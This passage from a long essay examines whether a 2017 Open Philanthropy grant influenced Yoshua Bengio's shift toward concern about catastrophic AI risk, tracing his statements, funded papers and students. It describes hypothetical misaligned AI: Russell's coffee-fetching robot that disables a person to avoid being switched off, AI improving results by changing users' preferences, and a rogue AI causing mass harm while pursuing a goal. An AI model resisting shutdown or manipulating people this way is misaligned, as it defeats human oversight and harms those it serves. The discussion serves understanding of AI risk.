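Bengio co-authored "BabyAI", which introduced a simulated world for studying how agents learn to follow simple instructions. It credits other funders. He also co-authored "Fortified Networks", on making neural networks harder to fool with slightly altered inputs. Its preprint names no funder, and neither does the preprint of Krueger's "Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift". Krueger's paper is about when a learning system might improve its results by changing the people it serves, as a recommendation system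 could do by changing its users' tastes. Of the three, it is the closest to Open Philanthropy's interest in systems that pursue a goal in ways their designers did not intend.

Krueger also worked with Aaron Courville, another professor at Mila, and several others on *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020). Its subject is reliability under new conditions, one of the two research priorities Dewey had set out in 2017. The usual way to train a model on data from several settings is to minimize its total error. Risk Extrapolation adds a penalty if the error is larger in some settings than in others:

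β × (variance of the errors) + (sum of the errors)

A larger β puts more weight on equal performance. The idea is that a rule which works equally well everywhere is more likely to reflect a real cause, while a shortcut will work better in some places than in others.

A standard test uses images of handwritten digits in red or green. During training, color predicts the right answer 80 or 90 percent of the time, more often than the digit's shape does. In the final test, the relationship between color and answer reverses. An ordinary model relied on color and got only 17 percent right, far worse than guessing. Risk Extrapolation got 69 percent, close to the best possible score of 75 percent. But some of these results are too high because researchers had tuned the settings on the test data. On four datasets from a stricter set of tests, the method's scores differed from those of ordinary training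 by less than one percentage point.

The preprint of this paper does not name a funder either, but the paper on expert guidance shows that a preprint without acknowledgements proves little. Krueger's papers would be weak evidence of the grant's effect in any case, because he was interested in AI safety before Open Philanthropy awarded it.

The grant may have supported papers that don't acknowledge it, and Bengio's group published far too many papers in these years for a few examples to settle the matter. Still, $400,000 a year could have supported about four students, who would normally produce a good number of papers in four years. If they had regularly credited Open Philanthropy, at least one example should have been easy to find. It seems more likely that the group rarely named the foundation, or that it used the money in ways that are hard to trace to particular papers.

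Bengio was not an author of either paper that acknowledges Open Philanthropy. The papers show that the grant paid for safety research at McGill, but not that it led Bengio to do any.

### What became of the students and their ideas

Open Philanthropy hoped the grant would help students become safety researchers. Three junior researchers on the funded papers, Arushi Jain, Khimya Khetarpal and Jessie Huang, can serve as a small test of whether it did.

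Jain kept working on risk for at least three years, as the 2021 paper on variance shows. Khetarpal stayed in reinforcement learning. A list of conference papers from Mila (2024) includes one by Khetarpal and six others on normalization and learning rates, which affect how well neural networks train. That paper is general machine learning research and not specifically about safety. Huang did not co-write any of the later papers discussed here. These publications don't show who employs the three now, or whether any of them has a job in AI safety.

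On this evidence, the grant helped train reinforcement learning researchers, at least one of whom continued with a safety-related subject. There is no sign that it produced a specialist in catastrophic risk at McGill. Three people are too few to judge the whole program, particularly when the students supported by Bengio's larger share are unknown. Some of them may have gone into safety research without acknowledging Open Philanthropy in a paper.

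Of the three professors named in the grant, only Bengio made AI safety his main work, and he did so after the funding had ended. Of the two McGill professors, Pineau was chief AI officer at the AI company Cohere by December 2025, and Precup was still dividing her time between McGill and Google DeepMind, according to *Pineau, Bengio join AI researchers jointly committing US$1M to OpenReview* (Hemmadi, 2025).

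Jain's work on variance has had some later influence. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) builds directly on the objective from the 2021 paper. It still subtracts a penalty for unpredictable results, but it uses a different statistical estimate of the variation and limits that estimate so that extreme values do not dominate. It descends from *Safe Option-Critic* through the 2021 paper, which the grant may not have funded. It belongs to risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, a field that long predates 2017 and is mostly concerned with making returns more dependable. Neither of the funded papers is known to have had a comparable influence on research into loss of control.

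## What did Bengio think about AI risk before 2023?

Before 2023 Bengio treated AI safety as a reasonable subject for other people to study. He worried more about what people would do with AI than about what AI might do by itself. He became more sympathetic to safety research in 2017. More than a year into the grant, he dismissed the threat from superintelligent AI as science fiction, but in 2019 he again became more sympathetic to safety research. By his own account, he did not change the direction of his research until 2023.

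Bengio's statements from before 2023 are better evidence of what he thought then than his later recollections, because people often remember their old opinions as simpler than they were. His recollections in 2023 differ from his earlier statements on at least two points.

### From dismissal to interest

In the 2017 online discussion of the grant, one commenter called Bengio's involvement a large change of mind. The commenter had found him dismissive of the whole subject at a conference three years earlier, and thought the Future of Life Institute's conference that year had won him over. This is one person's memory of one conversation, but Bengio's own statements support the account of his early views.

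In 2012 Bengio said that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, according to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024). He added that people should ask him again in ten years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In a 2023 interview, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he recalled that he first came across the idea that AI might threaten human existence at about the time of his 2012 remark. His student David Krueger was already very concerned about it, but Bengio paid little attention.

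Bengio stated his position before the grant most clearly in January 2016, in an exchange with the journalist Will Knight published in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016). Knight asked him whether an AI system might start improving itself and become difficult to control. Bengio replied that researchers did not build AI that way. He said a machine learned slowly, from millions of examples, and improved only at specialized tasks. He joked that the field should have called itself "artificial stupidity".

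Bengio's argument described the systems of 2016 well, but it was a weaker answer to people who worried about systems decades away, since those might learn quite differently. He agreed that people ought to talk about the eventual consequences of AI, though he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and job losses.

### The Asilomar conference

Bengio spoke in the opening session of the Asilomar conference in January 2017 and joined a panel the next day on whether and how researchers would create human-level AI, according to *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017). He was not on either of that afternoon's panels about superintelligence. Open Philanthropy helped sponsor the conference, and Karnofsky and Dewey attended.

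Soon afterwards he told Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, that the conversations about safe AI had "left a strong impression" on him. He particularly liked a talk by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who studies how to keep AI under human control, because it contained technical proposals and not only fears. Bengio agreed when Conn suggested that he had thought less about AI safety before the conference.

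The commenter was right that the conference affected Bengio, but his application for the Open Philanthropy grant may have come first. He told Conn that the conference had been useful "in the context of doing this grant" and for getting to know a community that was new to him. The interview appeared on January 19, months before Open Philanthropy made its award. He did not name the grant, but it was probably this one, since AI Impacts was expecting a safety center under Bengio by February. If so, he was already planning safety research when he arrived at Asilomar, and the prospect of funding may have been one reason he listened closely. This is the best evidence that the grant influenced his thinking, although the influence would have come from applying for it rather than from four years of funded work.

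He also signed the conference's principles. One of them would subject AI systems that can improve or copy themselves to strict control, and another concerns what people should develop superintelligence for (33rd Square, *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence*, 2017). He said he did not agree with all the wording but thought researchers should send a collective message, so his signature does not prove that he feared either kind of AI. Yann LeCun signed too, and two years later he argued that the danger of an accidental AI takeover was greatly exaggerated.

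One principle stated that designers should be able to assure that highly autonomous systems share human values. Bengio commented that "assured" was too strong, because perfect alignment might be impossible. He argued that people are born with some of their values, which makes those values hard for a machine to learn from data or for philosophers to discover by introspection. He wanted researchers to promise only that they would do their best.

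In January 2017, Bengio doubted that anyone could build machines that fully did what people wanted. This does not fit well with his 2023 comment to Obsolete that ten years earlier, or perhaps even five, he might have said that people would simply build smarter machines to do what they wanted. He had noticed the difficulty but did not yet regard it as a danger. A slightly misaligned system is only a nuisance unless it is very powerful, and he did not expect very powerful systems soon.

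Even at Asilomar, he thought the participants had paid too little attention to misuse. He saw two kinds of safety problem, one in which an AI system does something its designers did not intend and another in which people use it unethically. He considered irresponsible or malicious use one of the greatest dangers and believed a more equal society would reduce it.

### What worried him during the grant

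Bengio gave his most dismissive answer on superintelligence while the grant was running. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews published in November 2018, Ford (2018) asked him about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that a superintelligent AI might improve itself repeatedly and threaten humanity. "I'm not concerned about these things", Bengio answered, though he thought it was fine for some people to study them. He said such scenarios did not fit the way researchers built AI. They might become realistic in a few decades, but for now he considered them science fiction. He thought the fears were perhaps drawing attention away from problems that governments could already act on.

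He would not guess when human-level AI would arrive, but he did not expect it in the next few years. He thought machines still lacked, among other things, an understanding of cause and effect, which lets people handle new situations. He told Ford that research was like climbing a hill and finding more hills behind it, so nobody could know how many breakthroughs remained.

Bengio had plenty of other worries about AI. He had signed a letter to a Korean university that seemed to be moving towards research on autonomous weapons. He objected to letting machines decide whom to kill or whether to free a prisoner, because machines had no moral understanding. He worried that companies could use AI to manipulate voters and consumers, and that face recognition would soon let a government build a surveillance state. He also did not trust profit-maximizing companies to regulate themselves.

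The same month, Mila drew attention to another interview, with MIT Technology Review, under a headline that described Bengio as worried about AI's future. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio, one of the fathers of AI* (2018) summarized his aims as ending talk of an AI arms race and making the technology more accessible to the developing world, rather than preventing a catastrophe. Slashdot's *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern AI* quotes a long part of the interview. In it, Bengio said that AI research tended to concentrate power, money and talent in a few companies, and that this was dangerous even in a democracy. He also wanted laws and treaties against killer robots, though he accepted defensive weapons that would destroy drones.

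He gave similar answers in January 2019, when he told the journal Nature that the most worrying work was going on out of sight, in military laboratories, security organizations and companies that served governments or the police. Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019) reports the interview and adds that Bengio had just joined other researchers in asking Amazon to stop selling face recognition software to police departments.

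In March he called the "Terminator scenario" ridiculous, according to The New York Times' *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About ‘Killer Robots.’* (2019). He meant a machine with human emotions that turns on its creator, and he said people who imagined this were projecting their own psychology onto machines. Most safety researchers would have agreed with him. The system in Karnofsky's example needs no emotions or wish for freedom to tamper with its sensor. Bengio's remark is therefore weak evidence of his view of the risks that Open Philanthropy cared about. His answer to Ford is better evidence, since Ford asked directly about an existential threat.

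### Governance work

Bengio acted on much of his concern about misuse through public policy. He served on the steering committee of the Montreal Declaration, a set of ten principles for the responsible development of AI. A forum at the Université de Montréal produced a first draft in November 2017, a few months after the grant. Consultations followed with the public and with philosophers, sociologists, lawyers and AI researchers, and about 500 people attended the signing on December 4, 2018.

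In *The Montreal Declaration*, an essay published in The Conversation to mark the occasion, Bengio wrote that autonomous weapons had concerned him from the beginning. He also explained how AI can make discrimination worse. If police use a system to decide which neighborhoods are dangerous, they send more officers there, the officers report more crimes, and the new figures make those neighborhoods look even more dangerous. He also discussed job losses and argued for a guaranteed income, but did not mention superhuman AI.

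From 2020 to 2022, Bengio led the working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, through which governments cooperate on AI policy. He has said he took up this work because the growing use of deep learning in industry made him think more about the technology's effects on society. He did not credit the safety community or Open Philanthropy.

Bengio's governance work shows that, well before ChatGPT, he was willing to spend time on the harm his own field might do. In 2018 he wrote that he had a duty to speak because his scientific reputation made governments and journalists listen to him. In 2023 he used the same reputation to warn of extinction. But his earlier governance work was mostly meant to prevent harms that existing technology could cause, and the 2017 grant was for a different problem.

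### The 2019 debate

By 2019 Bengio took the possibility of losing control of AI more seriously. That year LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published a short article arguing that intelligent machines would have no drive to dominate people unless somebody built it in. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell, Bengio and others discussed it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

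Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals can give an AI system the same intermediate aims, such as gaining power and staying switched on. Russell's example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the reward is 1 and there is a probability p that a person switches the robot off before it succeeds. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is

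1 − p

If the robot can disable the person without losing any reward, its expected reward from doing so is 1. So disabling the person is the best policy for any p above zero, even though the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

Zador objected that in reality attacking people would be risky, because they might retaliate. If attacking gives the robot a probability q of failing to deliver the coffee, then attacking helps only when q is less than p. LeCun objected that designers would have to be extremely foolish to give a powerful machine such a crude goal with no safeguards, and that they could correct the goal when problems appeared. Russell answered that companies were already giving powerful systems the wrong goals. Facebook, where LeCun worked, had stopped maximizing clicks because doing so had bad effects.

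Bengio acted partly as a moderator, asking LeCun to respond to Russell's point and then summarizing both sides. He thought they mainly disagreed about whether people could solve the problem of misaligned values. He considered it reasonable to expect a solution, but he was not sure. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell would not accept a one in a thousand chance of an existential disaster.

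Bengio also made his own arguments, several of which supported Russell. LeCun had proposed using a second, equally powerful AI system to set the goals of the first. He compared the second system to a discriminator, a neural network that judges the output of another network during training. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a judge that never changes ends up producing one kind of output instead of learning to imitate the data properly. He concluded that researchers still had much to learn about teaching machines moral goals. He liked Russell's proposal that an AI system should be uncertain about what people want and avoid actions that might hurt them.

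Bengio could not rule out that a future system would surpass human intelligence and defeat attempts to give it harmless goals. He did not expect this soon, but he called for more research and thought it was not too early to start thinking about the problem. He also warned that as people, companies and perhaps AI systems became more powerful, misaligned goals could threaten all of society and leave little time to react.

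In 2019 Bengio defended research on a danger that he had recently called science fiction. This was a noticeable change from 2018, when he told Ford that he was not concerned and that fears of superintelligence might be a distraction. Some of the difference comes from the questions, since Ford had asked about runaway self-improvement, which Russell's argument doesn't depend on. Bengio was also talking to colleagues who knew the subject in 2019, and he still distinguished his concerns from the Terminator stories in the media.

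The debate probably did not cause the change in Bengio's views. He sided with Russell on several points from early on. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, a reader who often agreed with Russell and Bengio later doubted that anyone had significantly changed their mind.

### Reading *Human Compatible*

Russell's book *Human Compatible* is a likelier cause. Bengio read and evaluated a draft before it came out in 2019. He recalled in 2023 that it had made him more aware of a possible existential risk if people lost control of superhuman AI. He understood the arguments intellectually but had not absorbed what they meant for him and his career. In his interview with Obsolete, he said the book made him begin to see that the problem was "not so easy". His comments in the Facebook debate fit this memory well.

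Bengio still believed that AI research was on a good course, for reasons he says were common among his colleagues. Human-level AI seemed far away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected AI to bring society large benefits long before it became dangerous. He also thought human-level AI would probably work quite differently from existing methods, so he did not see how anyone could design safety mechanisms for it in advance.

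All of these arguments depend on human-level AI being a long way off. If it might arrive within a few years and resemble existing systems, the benefits can no longer be relied on to come well before the dangers, and researchers have something definite to work on. Bengio could accept from Russell's book that the control problem was difficult and still keep all of these arguments, until ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave him a reason to drop them.

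However, Bengio's later account of his old timeline is simpler than what he said at the time. In 2023 he wrote that human-level AI had seemed decades to centuries away. But in June 2019 he said "It could be ten years, it could be 100 years", and that nobody could know (Takahashi, 2019, *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI*). He probably meant this as an admission of ignorance and not as a forecast. Still, he did not completely exclude an early arrival, though he had no reason to plan for one.

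His research continued as before. For almost a decade he had been trying to give neural networks the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call System 2, which he thought was among the abilities AI most needed to reach the human level. By August 2023 he had spent more than two years on a new training method that might provide it, so he had begun that work by about the time the grant was due to end. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but he himself worked on making AI more capable. He later counted himself among the researchers who had been racing to build systems that nobody knew how to control.

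### What this means for the grant

Bengio was already interested in safety by January 2017, before he received the grant, so that interest is poor evidence that the grant influenced him. After holding the grant for more than a year, he still told Ford that he was not concerned about superintelligence. If regular contact with funded students and Open Philanthropy's advisers was changing his view of the danger, the change was slow or he was not showing it in public.

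Bengio became more concerned in 2019, during the grant, but he credits Russell's book. Russell directed the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy also funded. The foundation may therefore have influenced Bengio more through its support for Russell than through its grant to Mila, though Russell might well have written the book without the foundation's help.

The grant could still have kept Bengio open to a subject he might have forgotten after Asilomar. A professor whose students work on safety hears about it in meetings, reads their drafts and has a reason to accept when asked to evaluate a book on it. By 2022, Bengio might have been more willing to believe the arguments than a colleague who had heard them once at a conference.

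The grant may also have made it easier for Bengio to leave AI safety to others. He was content that some people were working on it, and some of them may have been in his own group. He could support them without asking whether his own research was dangerous.

Private records could help decide between these possibilities. Any notes from Open Philanthropy's planned conversations with him might show whether his questions changed before 2019. Letters about *Human Compatible* might show why he read the draft. If Russell sent it because they had met at Asilomar, the grant probably had little to do with his reading it. But if a grant-funded student or an Open Philanthropy adviser suggested he read it, the grant would deserve some credit for the clearest change in his views before ChatGPT.

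His former students could say whether he took part in their discussions of safety or only approved the funding. It would be especially useful to find an argument that he learned from them, that was not in Russell's book, and that he used before November 2022. Without such evidence, the grant plausibly kept him open to concerns about AI risk, but his known statements can be explained without it.

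## What does Bengio say changed his mind in 2023?

Bengio says ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind by convincing him that human-level AI might be only a few years away. He gives his fullest account in an essay he published on August 12, 2023.

### From ChatGPT's failures to a new timeline

Bengio writes that when ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. He found some incoherent answers and took them as a sign that it was still far from System 2, the deliberate reasoning he had spent years trying to give neural networks. He had expected this, and in an essay for DeepLearning.AI from about that period, he argued that "simply scaling up is not going to fill the gap" between AI and people. Scaling up means training the same kind of network with more data and computing power.

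Within a month or two he was much more impressed. He realized that ChatGPT had largely mastered language and could often pass for a person in conversation, which he had not expected. It still made things up and contradicted itself, but most of its answers at least looked like reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, he saw clear progress on System 2 abilities.

Bengio thought OpenAI had probably used more computing power and trained for longer or on better data, without fundamentally changing the design. He had argued in his own papers that System 2 reasoning needed ingredients these models lacked, yet scale seemed to have produced some of that reasoning without them.

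His own research made the remaining gap look smaller. In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* (March 2023), Bengio and Hu described the training method that Bengio hoped would supply the missing reasoning. They argued that a language model uses one network both to represent the world and to work out answers, and that these two jobs have different requirements. They wanted a compact model of the world and a separate, very large network that searches for answers consistent with that model.

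Their tool for this was the generative flow network, which builds an answer in steps. It learns to produce each possible answer x with a probability proportional to its score R(x):

P(x) ∝ R(x)

If there are two possible explanations, with scores of 3 and 1, the network should give the first one three quarters of the time and the second one quarter of the time. A system that only maximized its score would always give the first. Keeping both explanations lets a system show how uncertain it is, which Bengio thought was important for reasoning.

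He concluded that he had to shorten his timeline radically, to 5 to 20 years. He also expected AI to pass the human level soon after reaching it, because computers can share what they learn. According to Bengio, people exchange about 39 bits per second when they talk. At that rate, it would take about 13,000 years to pass on a trillion 16-bit numbers, roughly the contents of a very large neural network. Computers connected at 100 gigabits per second could do it in under three minutes.

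Bengio's change of mind was less clear-cut than the essay suggests. In a post published on March 21, a week after GPT-4 came out, Bengio and Hu still thought further scaling was "unlikely to resolve" the unreliability of language models. They pointed out that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some reasoning tasks. They may have written most of this before they saw GPT-4, but Bengio did not abandon the view afterwards. In July, he told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that AI still lacked some aspects of reasoning. He added that his own work led him to believe researchers could be close to a breakthrough.

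His new timeline therefore rested partly on confidence in his own research. Such confidence is weaker evidence than ChatGPT's performance, since scientists are often too optimistic about their own methods. It also means that some of his alarm came from his work on making AI more capable, which had no clear connection to the 2017 grant.

### How exact was the change?

Bengio described the change several times in 2023, and the numbers he gave varied. They appear in the essay, the Senate testimony, an interview with The New Yorker Radio Hour, and *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he published in June.

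| Occasion in 2023 | What he had expected | What he now expected |
|---|---|---|
| The New Yorker Radio Hour, after the March open letter | Human-level AI in perhaps 50 years | AI smarter than people in possibly as few as five years |
| FAQ, June | 20 to 100 years | 5 to 20 years, with 95 percent confidence |
| Senate testimony, July | A few decades to a century | A few years to a couple of decades |
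| Essay, August | Decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence |

The later estimates differ little. His June estimate was for superhuman AI and his August estimate was for human-level AI, but he expected one to follow quickly from the other. The percentages are his judgment rather than the result of a calculation. His recollections of his old timeline vary more, from 50 years to centuries, and in 2019 he had said that ten years was possible. In every version, though, he went from expecting to leave the danger to a later generation to expecting it during his own students' careers.

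### Two premises

In the fall of 2023, Bengio told the journalist Garrison Lovely, who was interviewing him for Obsolete, that when his timeline changed, it was like "one plus one equals two". He reasoned that AI smarter than people might arrive in five years and nobody knew how to make it safe, so there might not be enough time to find a solution.

He had most of the first premise from Russell's book by 2019, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave him the second.

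However, the first premise also became stronger in 2023. In the August essay, Bengio recalls that as his concern grew, he began reading more about AI safety and reached the "critically important conclusion" that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. In 2019 he had thought the problem was difficult but considered it reasonable to expect a solution. If he only learned this in 2023, he had learned less from four years of funding for safety research in his own group than the first hypothesis suggests.

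The June FAQ includes a poll that shows how much the timeline matters. Bengio asked readers to estimate four probabilities:

- P(A), that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford
- P(B), that if so, somebody will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic
- P(C), that if so, somebody will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned
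- P(D), that existing defenses will then prevent a catastrophe

The risk of a catastrophe is approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B and C each have a probability of 50 percent and that defenses work 80 percent of the time. Someone who gives A a probability of 5 percent gets a total risk of 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.75 percent. Someone who gives A 50 percent gets 7.5 percent, which is ten times as high, even though the two people agree about alignment, human malice and the strength of society's defenses.

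Bengio later added a reason for concern that doesn't depend on alignment being difficult. He told Lovely he had realized that even if researchers learned to build safe AI, somebody could use the same methods to build an unsafe one. That person might be a criminal, a terrorist, or one of the small minority of people who want AI systems that are smarter than humans, independent of them and able to look after their own interests. Bengio said this idea gave him "the creeps", and he thought governments should make it a crime to work towards such systems, as with human cloning. This concern extends the worry about misuse that he had before the grant.

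### What he said in public as his views changed

Bengio's statements from the spring and summer of 2023 are a useful check on the essay, because he made them while he was still changing his mind.

A few days before GPT-4 came out, Bengio gave an online talk about what ChatGPT lacked. VentureBeat reported that he called ChatGPT a "very small step" scientifically and "mostly an engineering advance". But he thought the attention it was getting was a wake-up call. He worried that competition would make companies more secretive, and said regulation would slow some things down, which was probably good.

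His tone was much more urgent by March 20, when Patriquin (2023) reported a new warning from him in *AI potentially ‘as destructive as nuclear bombs,’ Mila founder says*. In a column the next month, *A father of AI looks on from Montreal, sick with worry*, Patriquin (2023) reported that Bengio thought AI could become as destructive as nuclear bombs in as little as two years if its development continued without regulation. Bengio wrote in an email that wars, genocides and takeovers by radical groups had started with much less technological help. He was still talking mainly about what people might do with AI.

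Bengio signed the March 29 letter that asked for a six-month halt. Soon afterward, he wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that an unexpected acceleration had changed his opinion. This is the best early support for his later account, since he wrote it within weeks of changing his mind.

Most of that post was about disinformation, the concentration of power and companies' growing secrecy. He mentioned AI systems that might act against their programmers' intentions, but he said it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He also distanced himself from much of the "long-termist" view of existential risk. Long-termism gives great moral weight to the distant future and was popular among early supporters and funders of AI safety research.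 Bengio objected that distant risks are more uncertain and that harm to people alive today is more tangible.

Loss of control became more prominent in May. On May 18, Bove (2023) reported in *A.I. pioneer Yoshua Bengio says Big Tech's arms race threatens* that Bengio saw a danger to democracy and thought people might lose control of advanced AI within the decade. Four days later, Bengio (2023) set out a full argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He reasoned that human brains are biological machines, so researchers should eventually be able to build a machine with human-level intelligence. Such a machine would surpass people, because many copies of it could pool their experience. Researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, and a superintelligent system trained this way could do catastrophic harm if they failed to align it with human welfare. For example, an AI told to fix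 climate change might design a virus to kill much of humanity.

Bengio claimed only that somebody could build such a system, and he answered objections to each step of his argument. He compared a misaligned AI to a corporation that society tells to maximize profit within the law and that then lobbies to change the law. He also cited more than two decades of research in AI safety, a field he had been content to leave to others, as evidence that alignment is difficult.

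On May 30 Bengio joined more than 350 people in signing the statement on extinction risk (Goudarzi, 2023). On July 25 he testified to the Senate subcommittee. The part of his testimony about his change of mind is headed "Generative AI: the turning point." He told the senators that loss of control of AI could become possible in as little as a few years, and he asked for faster regulation, much more safety research and work on defenses against dangerous AI.

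These statements fit Bengio's essay well. He wrote that his concern "gradually grew" during the winter and spring, and his public warnings became stronger over that period. The statements also show that he worried about misuse first and developed his case on loss of control after he had shortened his timeline.

### The dispute over "lost"

Bengio opened the August essay by denying that he had ever told the BBC or anyone else that he felt lost over his life's work. On May 31, the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work* had quoted him as saying "You could say I feel lost", and Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets*, repeated the quotation the same day. According to Bengio, he had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful for humanity.

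Both versions include the remark about an emotional challenge, but they differ on what followed. Bengio may have been objecting to the headline, which went further than the quotation, or he may have forgotten a sentence from an interview ten weeks earlier. A recording would show what he said. The dispute doesn't affect his explanation of why he changed his mind, but it is a reason for some caution about his memory of exact words and feelings.

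The BBC also reported that Bengio would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realized how fast AI would develop. This agrees with his own explanation that he had misjudged the speed of progress, not the theoretical possibility of harm.

### Has the story stayed the same?

In later accounts, Bengio still says that ChatGPT made him reconsider and that he had previously thought the danger was far away, but he has changed the emphasis in three ways.

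First, Bengio now gives emotion more weight in his explanation. In the August essay he already wrote about his 20-month-old grandchild and about how painful it is for researchers to question the value of their work, but most of his explanation concerned what the new systems could do. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had known some of the safety arguments but had not taken them seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. He said "love, not fear" made him change direction. Pomeroy and Whiting's *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* gives a similar account from the World Economic Forum's meeting in January 2026, where Bengio wondered whether his grandchild would have a life, and live in a democracy, in 20 years.

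Bengio explained his change of mind most fully in April 2026 to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said he had been "hiding behind" the belief that AI would bring its benefits long before it became dangerous, because he was working on making AI smarter and wanted to feel good about it. He thought reason alone was usually too weak to overcome such a motive and that people needed another emotion to counter it, which for him was love of his children. After ChatGPT came out, he could no longer ignore the possibility of a disaster. He hoped somebody would reassure him, but talking to people who were less worried did not convince him.

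This is compatible with the August essay. His shorter timeline explains why he thought his family was in danger, since a catastrophe a century away would not have threatened his grandchild in the same way. His love for them explains why he acted on that belief.

Second, the change has become more sudden in his telling. Bengio told TIME in August 2023 that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, though he also said it took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In the essay from the same month, his first reaction was to search for mistakes. The essay's version is more convincing because it fits his cool remarks about ChatGPT in March.

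Third, he is inconsistent about how much he knew beforehand. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that about three years earlier he "started to understand" the possibility of catastrophic risk from very powerful AI. A few months later he told Wiblin that he had known about the risk of losing control for more than a decade, and had read some of the literature. The second version fits his 2019 debate with LeCun much better. The first probably describes when he started to take the risk seriously, but a reader who relied on it alone would miss any influence from before 2023.

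### Does he mention the grant?

Bengio does not mention the 2017 grant or Open Philanthropy in the August essay, where he thanks 15 people, including Krueger, but no funder. The TIME profile and the World Economic Forum interview do not mention the grant either. The published summary and highlights of his conversation with Wiblin mention Coefficient Giving only in a notice about job openings.

Bengio's silence about the grant is moderate evidence that it had no large influence he was aware of. He is willing to name people who affected him, including Russell and Krueger, and the essay was a natural place to name others. But scientists rarely discuss old grants when they explain their opinions, and this one was due to end two years before he wrote. If it influenced him through a student's questions or a paper he read for a meeting, he might remember the person or the idea without thinking of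 the grant.

### How reliable is his account?

Bengio's account is more credible because it is detailed, he wrote it within months of the events, and it includes unflattering admissions, such as his attempt to dismiss ChatGPT and his years of looking away from the risks. His later retellings add less support than their number suggests, because people who repeat a story tend to settle on one version. His statements from March and April 2023 are better evidence, because he made them before he had a finished story to fit them to.

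The timing also supports his account. If the grant had changed his mind gradually, his public warnings should have grown stronger between 2017 and 2022. They did somewhat in 2019, but the large change came within a few months of ChatGPT's release, after the grant was due to end. The new systems therefore very likely played a substantial part.

On the other hand, people are poor judges of slow influences on their own thinking, and they can credit a vivid event with the effects of everything that led up to it. Bengio would remember first using ChatGPT much more easily than a conversation with a student in 2018, even if that conversation had made him readier to believe what he saw. Almost everyone in AI was talking about ChatGPT in early 2023, so it was an obvious explanation for any change of mind that year.

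Bengio also has a motive, possibly unconscious, to credit new evidence rather than the grant. A scientist who warns of extinction is more persuasive if evidence changed his mind than if a foundation with strong views on the subject helped to change it. He acknowledged in the August essay that cognitive biases were probably still affecting his thinking. But he doesn't present his turn as purely scientific, and increasingly attributes it to love for his family. That openness makes it less likely that he is deliberately concealing any influence from the grant, though it doesn't rule out influences he never noticed.

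His account is therefore strong evidence about what set off his 2023 turn, but much weaker evidence about what prepared him for it. In his Senate testimony, he said LeCun had also shortened his timeline, yet LeCun still thought the warnings were overblown. A shorter timeline evidently did not alarm every researcher who adopted one. Bengio differed from LeCun in taking Russell's argument seriously, and perhaps also in temperament or in the people around him. He told Wiblin he did not know why the emotion that moved him to act did not do the same for others.

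## Could the grant have worked through Bengio's students and contacts?

The grant may have influenced Bengio without his noticing, by influencing the people around him. It could have paid for his students to work on AI safety, and they could then have changed his mind. It could have brought him into regular contact with Open Philanthropy's staff, advisers and other grantees. Or it could have left behind a group of safety researchers he turned to in 2023, after ChatGPT alarmed him.

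Each explanation requires several claims to all be true. The grant could have led to Bengio's turn through his students only if it paid for them, they would not otherwise have worked on safety, they discussed catastrophic risk with him, and those discussions affected what he later believed. If each of these four claims had, say, a 70 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the chance of all four being true would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. The explanation would then probably be false, even though each claim is plausible.

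Most of the evidence concerns one man, David Krueger, and much of his influence on Bengio seems to have come before the grant.

### David Krueger at Mila

Krueger told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, that he had been interested in AI since high school. He read warnings online that a superintelligent AI might escape human control and kill everyone, and he found them compelling, but he assumed such AI was centuries away. In 2012 he learned about deep learning from Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures and concluded that such AI might be only a few decades away. The next year he went to Montreal to study under Bengio. "I got into AI because I was worried", he wrote in his Future of Life Institute profile, *David Krueger*, and he named existential risk in particular.

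Krueger hoped the experts would explain why he was wrong. Instead, he told Mattila, he found that nobody in the field was really thinking about the problem or had good counterarguments. He has been trying to change that ever since, and told the Canadian parliamentary committee that he had talked about the risk at every chance for over a decade.

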